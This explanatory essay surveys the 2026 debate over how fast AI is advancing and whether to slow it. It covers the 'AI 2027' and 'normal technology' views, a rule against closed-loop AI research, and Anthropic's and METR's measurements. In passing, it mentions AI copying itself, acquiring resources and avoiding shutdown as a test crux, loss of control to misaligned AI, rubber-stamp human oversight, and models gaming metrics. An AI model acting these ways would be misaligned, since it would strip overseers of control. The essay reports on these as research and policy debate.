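| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. | Narayanan and Kapoor expect other methods of control to help manage the effects of AI. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. |
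| Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. | The "AI 2027" side might hand over important decisions later, after rigorous demonstrations that an AI is aligned or under control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain work for people. |
| Developers should disclose their safety measures and explain why they think their systems are safe. Independent auditors should test the systems, and the law should protect whistleblowers. | No reservation. |
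| Governments should build enough expertise to follow the industry and evaluate models. | No reservation. |
| It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. | No reservation, though neither side wants people to force AI into everything as fast as possible. |
| Rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it. | The "AI 2027" side expects automated research to cause an explosion of capability. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks to prevent one. |

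On disclosure, auditing and whistleblowers, the two sides agree on substance and not just wording, because both would require a company to do the same thing. Both want auditors to examine systems during training as well as at the end of it, which goes further than one might expect from Narayanan and Kapoor, who place most of the risk at deployment. The agreement on alignment is weaker. Both sides would fund the same research and be equally careful with today's systems, but if alignment remained unsolved as AI approached superhuman ability, the "normal technology" side would rely on other controls, while the existential-risk side would see a reason to stop.

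Kokotajlo and his colleagues fear AI more than Narayanan and Kapoor do, yet they are the ones who can imagine putting it in charge of critical systems some day, because they think it will eventually be capable enough for the question to arise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on deciding how to use it.

The signatories write that wider use of AI helps defenders prepare for cyberattacks and teaches everyone more about AI's strengths and weaknesses. If they believe this, they would find it hard to support together a slowdown that keeps existing models away from ordinary users, but they could still support a limit on building new ones.

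The Asterisk essay proposes neither. It calls for governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion and for companies to quickly publish information about capabilities, safety incidents and test results. It doesn't say what a government should do if it finds such an explosion. A shared warning system is valuable, since Carlsmith's "brakes" would be useless without one, but the two sides could build it together and still disagree completely about how to respond to a warning.

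### Why the near future looked the same to both sides

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had debated five months before the joint essay, in Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), a podcast episode. Narayanan predicted that the world in 2027 would look more or less as it did in 2025, and Kokotajlo said he thought so too. In his scenario, AI improves rapidly inside the companies building it during 2027 and transforms the economy only in 2028.

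That exchange helps explain why participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about so little. Until AI research is almost fully automated, the two theories predict nearly the same things for people outside AI labs. Agreement about the next few years is therefore weak evidence that the views are close, and an uneventful year in the wider economy does little to show which is right.

They disagreed when they turned to superintelligence. Narayanan disputed the whole premise. In chess, he said, limited computing ability holds people back, so a machine can be vastly better. He thinks most tasks are more like writing, where more computing doesn't remove the obstacles. People disagree about what good writing is, writers lack knowledge they could gain only through real-world experiments, and there may be a limit to how persuasive any text can be.

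Kokotajlo answered with a more modest definition, under which an AI is superintelligent if it is better than the best humans at every important cognitive task, even by a small margin. A limit on how good writing can get wouldn't rule that out. Narayanan then asked why a small margin would produce a dramatic acceleration.

Kokotajlo's answer relied on speed. His team estimated that AI systems slightly better than the best human researchers would make AI research about 25 times faster. One of their methods started from AI researchers that work 30 times as fast as people. The company's chips would run no faster, so each unit of work would get only a thirtieth of the usual computing power. The team therefore asked researchers at AI companies how much slower their work would go with less computing power. If, hypothetically, having a thirtieth of the computing power cut their pace to a third, the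 net gain would be tenfold (30 × 1/3). The estimate depends heavily on how much AI research relies on large experiments, and asking researchers to imagine a shortage is a rough way to find out.

Kokotajlo expects an army of superintelligent AIs to automate the rest of the economy in about a year, where a normal technology might take twenty. He argued that in many fields a few people work several times faster than their competent colleagues, and he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the physical limit lay just above the fastest person so far. He also pointed to how quickly American factories switched from cars to planes in the Second World War.

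That estimate assumes the government will act as if it were at war. Kokotajlo imagines the president working with AI companies to cut regulations because the United States fears losing to China. Many of the bottlenecks in "AI as Normal Technology" are laws and cautious institutions, so the two sides disagree partly about what governments will do. A government that chose to keep its regulations would already be slowing AI down.

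Narayanan faced similar questions from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* She begins by dividing his proposed speed limit into two parts: developers have to wait for a product to fail in the real world before they can learn from the failure, and people may refuse to be test subjects in the meantime. Neither part applies very well to AI research, because a laboratory can run many of its experiments on its own computers.

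Kokotajlo's past predictions give each side some support. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor praise his 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" for its "eerily accurate" predictions about the technology. He conceded in a podcast discussion with one of them that his predictions about its social effects mostly went in the wrong direction. His record is a reason to take his forecasts of AI capabilities seriously and to be more sceptical of his forecast that the economy will change within a year.

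The guide, published two months before the joint essay, also has a section on why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between the views. One reason may be that its authors define their thesis by how improvements in AI come to affect society. Someone who accepts that account holds the normal technology view whatever date they expect for any particular advance. Moving the "AI 2027" timeline back by ten years would therefore give a later takeoff, not a middle ground.

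### An experiment in persuasion

The joint essay records what a few prominent people were willing to sign. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more systematic test, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of the danger and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts. They had been recommended by members of the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, so they may have been more worried than experts in general.

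The participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
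| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small change in the concerned group's estimates. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4. So these three had come to expect society to respond better.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either. Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds, and concentrated on those that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between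 a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Much of the public argument is about progress in AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects, but many of those capabilities and the economic effects were not strong cruxes.

The answer to a good question can change one person's estimate a lot and still leave most of the gap between the two sides. In one of the study's illustrations, a sceptic starts at 1% and thinks there is a one-in-five chance of an alarming result. That result would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 3.4%, which is more than triple the starting figure but still far below 20%. Its absence would lower the estimate to 0.4%.

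The two groups still had different expectations about the long run. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about when AI would become far better than people at everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. However, the groups gave similar probabilities, 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years.

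These expectations rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals went extinct after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds, which suggests that people's views on AI risk depend partly on whom they trust.

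The forecasters' record so far doesn't show which side to trust. The participants in an earlier tournament had split in the same way, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. It found that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall. It is also not unusual for an adversarial collaboration to end with neither side changing its mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one and found that about 34% reported a change of belief on either side, 24% reported none and 41% thought the answer was complicated.

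The study is limited as evidence about the present dispute because it is three years old, it involved 22 people, and the sceptics were not defending "AI as Normal Technology", which didn't yet exist. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), with a subtitle about the limits of such collaboration.

Still, two of its findings matter for a slowdown. The sceptics said they would change their minds if someone demonstrated dangerous abilities in the real world, and the concerned group said that years without such a demonstration would reassure them. Both groups could therefore learn something if researchers had more time to test AI before it advanced further. Many sceptics also considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as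 a 25% chance. The remark shows that people can agree on precautions without agreeing on a probability, though few policymakers would treat those two numbers alike.

### A rule against closing the loop

The joint essay discussed AI before and after strong AGI. In the comments, a reader asked whether AI would still be normal technology in an intermediate case, where it did 60 to 70% of AI research but people remained essential for creative ideas and direction.

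In his September 2026 note, prompted by Anthropic's figures on automation in its own research, Narayanan said in effect that people would remain a bottleneck, because they would still do the work between tasks that is too hard to specify. He also thinks this is good for safety. People don't need to check every task, but they need enough points in the process to exercise oversight, and companies have to invest in understanding and controlling their systems. If they do, he writes, greater capability doesn't have to make AI less safe.

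That is why he prefers a rule on closed-loop AI research to limits on computing power or thresholds based on superintelligence or harm. A limit on computing power would restrict a large training run that people supervise closely, but not a smaller one that AI runs by itself. A harm threshold takes effect only after something has gone wrong, and a superintelligence threshold requires regulators to recognise superintelligence, which Narayanan doubts is a coherent idea.

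Narayanan was pleased that OpenAI agreed with him. The company had just written that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until this could be done safely, and that the decision should depend on human control and informed democratic choices. *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, instead defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. That definition would cover a very capable model even if people directed every step of the research, while Narayanan's rule would apply to a weaker model if nobody was directing the research.

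Ben Lorica, a data scientist who writes about AI and describes himself as cautious about new regulation, doubts that either kind of line would be easy to enforce. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), he asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a company that uses a coding agent to improve its training software, or one whose agent runs experiments and picks the best results. He distinguishes a single limited improvement from an improvement to the process that produces further improvements, but it isn't obvious how an inspector would tell them apart. He thinks it would be more practical, at least in principle, to make companies test internal models before using them to build successors, though someone would still have to decide what counts as passing.

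Another weakness of Narayanan's version is that a company could keep a person in the loop by having someone approve hundreds of results a day without understanding them. OpenAI warned about people overseeing research processes "they no longer understand", and approving a result doesn't prove that the reviewer understands it. A workable rule would have to specify what the human reviewer must be able to explain, reject or stop.

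Even so, the proposal moves the normal technology view closer to its opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that risks arise at deployment, but a closed-loop rule restricts development. Events in the summer of 2026 also made that claim harder to defend. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States came from experiments with unreleased models, so safeguards on public release would not have stopped them.

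Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a model with internet access is deployed in the sense that matters, even if its developer calls the exercise a test. That would preserve the claim that harm comes from deployment. But if deployment includes what a laboratory does with its own models, then a policy focused on deployment has to cover work inside the laboratory, where the other side has wanted supervision all along.

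Narayanan still defends his main thesis in the same note. In October he discussed the normal technology view on the *New York Times* podcast The Ezra Klein Show, in an episode whose title, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), restates his distinction between capability and power.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil on pausing now

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which makes him a gradualist compared with Kokotajlo, but he isn't one of the normal technology authors and doesn't speak for them. Patel had expected a debate, but he reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that the two agreed on much more than he thought they would.

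They differed mainly over a "software-only singularity", a fast takeoff in which companies' stock of chips is fixed and their data roughly fixed, but AI systems learn to use both so much more efficiently that they might make ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too thin for high confidence and put the probability at 10 to 20% over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it at over 50%. Kokotajlo also thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027.

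Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless somebody substantially slows the AI companies down. That is still an extreme forecast, but it depends on what governments and companies do, and it doesn't assume that everyone will die in that time.

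According to Patel, both men thought their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either was high enough to require a sensible plan. Both also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a global treaty on superintelligence. Erdil accepts much of the case for preparing, even though he sees at most a 20% chance of a takeoff by 2029.

They disagreed about pausing now. Kokotajlo wants a substantial slowdown, while the episode has a chapter on "Why Ege thinks it's too early to pause". Calling a pause too early leaves open whether a later one would be right. Bostrom and Amodei worry that researchers can't learn enough from weaker models. The episode's subtitle, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", suggests a different concern about timing, that the public and its leaders might not learn enough either.

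In the earlier worked example, the two men's probabilities could lead to different policies. With the example's invented values, a 12-month delay is worthwhile if a fast takeoff is more than about 22% likely. Erdil's estimate is just below that threshold, and Kokotajlo's is well above it. But the example assumes that a fast takeoff without a delay would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If that chance is above about 28%, someone who thinks a fast takeoff is 15% likely, the middle of Erdil's range, should also want the delay.

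The other important disagreement in the conversation was about how dangerous a takeoff would be, and much depends on the answer. The participants discussed how future AIs with far greater numbers and cognitive power than humans would treat us, and how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice.

### What each side would stop today

The people who wrote the joint essay have since moved in different directions on slowing down AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published on 1 December, the AI Futures Project called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. The joint essay, which Lifland had co-written a year earlier, did not call for a slowdown. He may not have changed his mind about whether one would be desirable, since the essay included only what both sides could accept.

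Narayanan's proposal would stop almost nothing at present, because it would forbid something companies have not yet done. In the Anthropic figures he was discussing, the highest level of automation was still at zero, and OpenAI had written that fully autonomous self-improvement wasn't happening. Both sides now want governments to pay special attention to AI that builds AI, but the existential-risk side would halt research that companies are doing today.

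The size of that difference depends on which side is right about the technology. If Kokotajlo is right that full automation is likely in 2027, Narayanan's rule could start to restrict companies within about a year. If Narayanan is right that people will remain indispensable, companies will have little reason to break the rule, and it will burden them little. This makes the rule easier for him to support than a general pause, which would be a burden even if no takeoff was coming.

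Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland have some reason to accept such a rule too. They agreed in the Asterisk essay that partial automation speeds up research without causing a dramatic acceleration, so a limit set at full automation would take effect before the acceleration they fear most. But a regulator who misjudged how much of the research people still controlled, or who found out a few months late, might discover that the research was already fully automated. An earlier pause would leave more time to notice such a mistake, and whether that extra time justifies pausing early depends on how close the laboratories already are to full automation.

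## What measurements say about how fast AI is moving

Anthropic has provided the most detailed public evidence on how close AI laboratories are to automating their own research. AI is clearly speeding up research at the company, but statistics on jobs and growth in the wider economy show much smaller effects so far.

### What AI does inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) set out three things for the public to follow: how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

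People still supervised the work that AI led. Anthropic's own models also supplied the ratings behind the estimate, but a lenient rater would have inflated both the February and August figures, so the rise between them is better evidence than either figure alone.

Claude's share of the company's code is much higher. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. A securities filing in October put the share for September above 90%. Other figures from inside the company vary widely:

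| Measure of the speed-up at Anthropic | Factor |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 |
| The same, third quarter of 2026 | over 45 |
| Output with AI compared with none, estimated by research staff in March 2026 | 4 |
| Speed at one's own work, from informal staff polls in October 2026 | 12 |
| Rate at which the company's models improve, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 |

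The figure in the last row, which comes from outside evaluators, matters most for a fast takeoff, and it is the smallest. Faster coding speeds up only the parts of research that consist of coding. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail. Anthropic itself said the factor of eight almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

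The staff estimates are also weak evidence, but for a different reason. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey was of little use for judging the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's own survey (2026), the median estimates were that AI multiplied respondents' speed by three but the value of their work by only 1.4 to two.

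Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI at all if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It considers this very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, was more impressed by the code figures. He calculated that writing eight times as much code of the same quality as before should make a researcher more than twice as productive under any standard economic model, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

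### METR's estimate

METR then tried to measure the speed of progress itself. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, so they relied on the company's records of how those models performed.

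Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The company's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on what is assumed about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the team settled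 on a factor of about two, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

Someone who sees only released models has even less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public record also fits a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the scores of internal models rule out that explanation.

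The result also depends on the baseline. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. METR's baseline therefore covers a period when the whole field had already sped up, which makes a further doubling more striking, although Anthropic may have been unusually slow for part of that period, which would make it less so. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated their recent training on that kind of work, so the gains may be narrower than a single index suggests.

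METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

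Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover estimates of progress in methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it splits its computing power between capabilities and safety. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's reputation, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic's reason for secrecy has some force, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would work against a slowdown, but a government inspector could see the evidence without publishing it.

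The assessment still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, the company considered a factor above two plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

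That difference matters because some of Anthropic's safety commitments depend on how much its research has sped up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If a slowdown is to start at a threshold, someone has to notice promptly when it is crossed, and in this case the outside opinion arrived almost four months later.

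### Forecasts of automated research

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. If the overall pace doubles and AI accounts for 80% of that speed-up, counted proportionally, AI multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 for an overall speed-up of 1.3 and 2.4 for a speed-up of 3, so the five-month lead depends heavily on METR's central figure.

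The project forecasts several milestones, most of which fall well short of strong AGI. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Each milestone concerns a single occupation, so an AI could reach either one and still be unable to do a lawyer's or a nurse's job.

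| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo), 2031 (Lifland) and 2031 (Larsen) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033, in the same order |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
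| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the authors of the update expect it in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

The table shows how quickly the forecasters respond to new evidence, but its dates are for different milestones, so they don't show one forecast moving back and forth. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change partly to faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used improved methods but barely changed the dates. Three months later, METR's assessment led the forecasters to move their dates much further.

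The November update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone is close to strong AGI, and the forecast assumes that automated research will quickly lead to it. The update was published in a hurry and warns of possible errors in its modelling, but says they are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

### From delegated tasks to an explosion

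In his September note on Anthropic's figures, Narayanan distinguished four things that people often conflate: delegating tasks to AI, automating a process, making faster progress, and setting off an intelligence explosion. He argues that none of them guarantees the next. The measurements provide different evidence about each step.

AI can do most of the tasks in a job while people still decide what to do next, which describes Anthropic well. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". So neither Claude's 90% share of the code nor its 26% share of the research shows that a company can do without its researchers.

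*From an automated process to faster progress.* Research output can grow faster than models improve, as the gap between 45 times the code and twice the progress suggests. But METR's estimate also shows that progress can speed up long before AI automates the whole research process. Narayanan's distinction is sound, though less reassuring now that progress has sped up.

A company that doubles its speed and stays there will get twice as far in a year. An explosion in AI progress requires the speed to keep rising, with each improvement in AI leading to another at least as large, even as the remaining problems get harder. We can't tell from a year of data since October 2025 whether that will happen. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details about bottlenecks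 are among the redacted evidence.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows why the last human tasks matter so much. Suppose research consists of steps that follow one another, and AI makes a share *s* of the work instantaneous. The whole process then runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. If *s* is 26%, research goes 1.35 times as fast; at 50% it goes twice as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times. (Anthropic's 26% isn't a share of working time, so the first figure is only an illustration.) While people still do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, but cutting their share to a hundredth makes it ten times faster again. Narayanan's bottleneck and Kokotajlo's late, sudden acceleration both follow from this formula. The two disagree about whether AI will ever take over the last few per cent of the work.

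### Can AI do the remaining part?

Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks it will. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI research resembles mathematics because researchers can check many of their results automatically. They can measure how well a language model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. An AI that is good only at this kind of research could still produce broad gains. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for much else.

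Patel expects AI researchers of this kind to make the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, in one year. That would be roughly a sixfold acceleration, three times what METR measured.

Cindy Wu replied that most of the work is in defining a good measure, because a model may learn to raise its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. Patel answered partly with a study he had funded with a Princeton student. They compared the data and model designs that researchers had used since 2019 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The improvements came mainly from filtering data and generating it artificially, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This weakens the claim that AI progress has to wait for experience in the outside world. It doesn't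 fully answer Wu's objection, because somebody still has to decide which data count as better for abilities that are hard to score.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment on this weakness. The experimenters gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, then asked the human researchers to grade the results. The agents could build the software for their experiments but failed at the rest. They used feedback badly and continued with approaches that had plainly stopped working.

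Anthropic got a much better result when it fixed the goal in advance. It asked AI agents to find out how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours and designed every experiment themselves, though their method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

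These two experiments suggest that agents are already excellent at pursuing a goal somebody has defined but much worse at choosing one. Their judgement also shows signs of improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The comparison is tilted in the models' favour because Anthropic chose moments when the human choice was poor. The trend is still relevant, and Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from small improvements anyway, with few steps that require rare insight.

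The AI Futures Project also denies that gradual automation counts against its forecasts, which show growth becoming very steep without a sudden jump. Narayanan accepts that recursive self-improvement deserves serious attention. But he told machine learning researchers in July that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, which is a claim about the economy outside the laboratory.

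### Jobs, growth and adoption

The economic data mostly support him so far. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 study by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than among their peers. This is a gap between groups, so it doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of young people's jobs. Some would-be programmers, for example, may have taken other work. But a gap of that size suggests that AI can affect entry-level hiring long before the effect shows up in national employment figures.

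National statistics also lag. Earlier in the year, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that British and American employment figures showed little sign of AI. One expert it interviewed pointed out that these figures describe the economy as it was some months earlier, while much of the progress in software engineering was only a few months old.

The economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6%. Neither number measures diffusion, since a data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, whether or not anyone later uses it to work better. A rise in productivity would count against the normal technology view, but Furman calls the signs of one "debatable and not large".

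Sales have grown far faster. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly flat over the two months to the end of November. Revenue shows that customers want AI, but a firm may buy a lot of it well before it has reorganised its work enough to benefit.

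*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes that the average user matters much. It argues that they studied the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals that buy a sepsis predictor after long meetings, but that the boldest adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. People can use a chatbot without asking their institution. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. Among US government employees, 51% said they used AI daily or several times a week.

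These figures show that AI can spread without going through institutions, which "AI as Normal Technology" underestimated. They don't show how much depends on AI, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan counts as a user just as much as one who lets it write the plan. The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor guide to importance. It points to media reports that officials may have used a chatbot to work out tariffs, which would have taken only a single session. The US government denied this. A bad decision made quickly with AI is also hardly evidence of economic transformation, though it is a reason to worry about what a few powerful people can do with AI.

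The argument is stronger for AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, the three adopters that matter most in the project's scenario. The laboratories face little regulation and have already adopted their own tools.

The two sides also explain the slow development of self-driving cars differently. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute it to safety. The AI Futures Project notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and argues that the delay came from how much data the machines needed, and that future AI may need less. This is a fair reply about how fast AI can learn, but it is less relevant to how soon people would let AI drive, because regulators and passengers would still want evidence that a system that learned quickly was safe.

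### The joint forecasts, a year later

The joint essay in Asterisk also contains enough forecasts to score, although several use words such as "possible" that make them hard to refute.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI may saturate all the benchmarks in the leading models' 2025 technical reports by 2027 or 2028. | On course |
| AI will not independently discover new science by early 2029. | Failed |
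| Before strong AGI, AI will not work autonomously for long periods. | Very hard to defend |
| Partial automation will speed up AI research, but not dramatically. | Disputed |
| People will still do most jobs in early 2029. | Holding so far |
| AI may still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029. | Too early to score |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. | Undecided, but no longer common ground |

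A benchmark is saturated when AI gets nearly everything on it right. On SWE-bench, where models must fix real software bugs, scores rose from a few per cent to saturation in two years. On CORE-Bench, where models must reproduce published research, scores rose from about 20% to saturation in 15 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Both sides expected this but disagree about what it means. Narayanan and Kapoor think high scores are little evidence of whether AI can do a job, while the "AI 2027" side regards some of these tests as important evidence about automated research.

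The forecast about new science failed more than two years before its deadline. In November 2026, a system that the startup Physical Superintelligence ran on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that the system found the proof by the third day. The result limits how much faster quantum computers can be on a broad class of problems. In the same month, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. People chose these problems, but human mathematicians also get credit for discovery when they prove conjectures that others posed.

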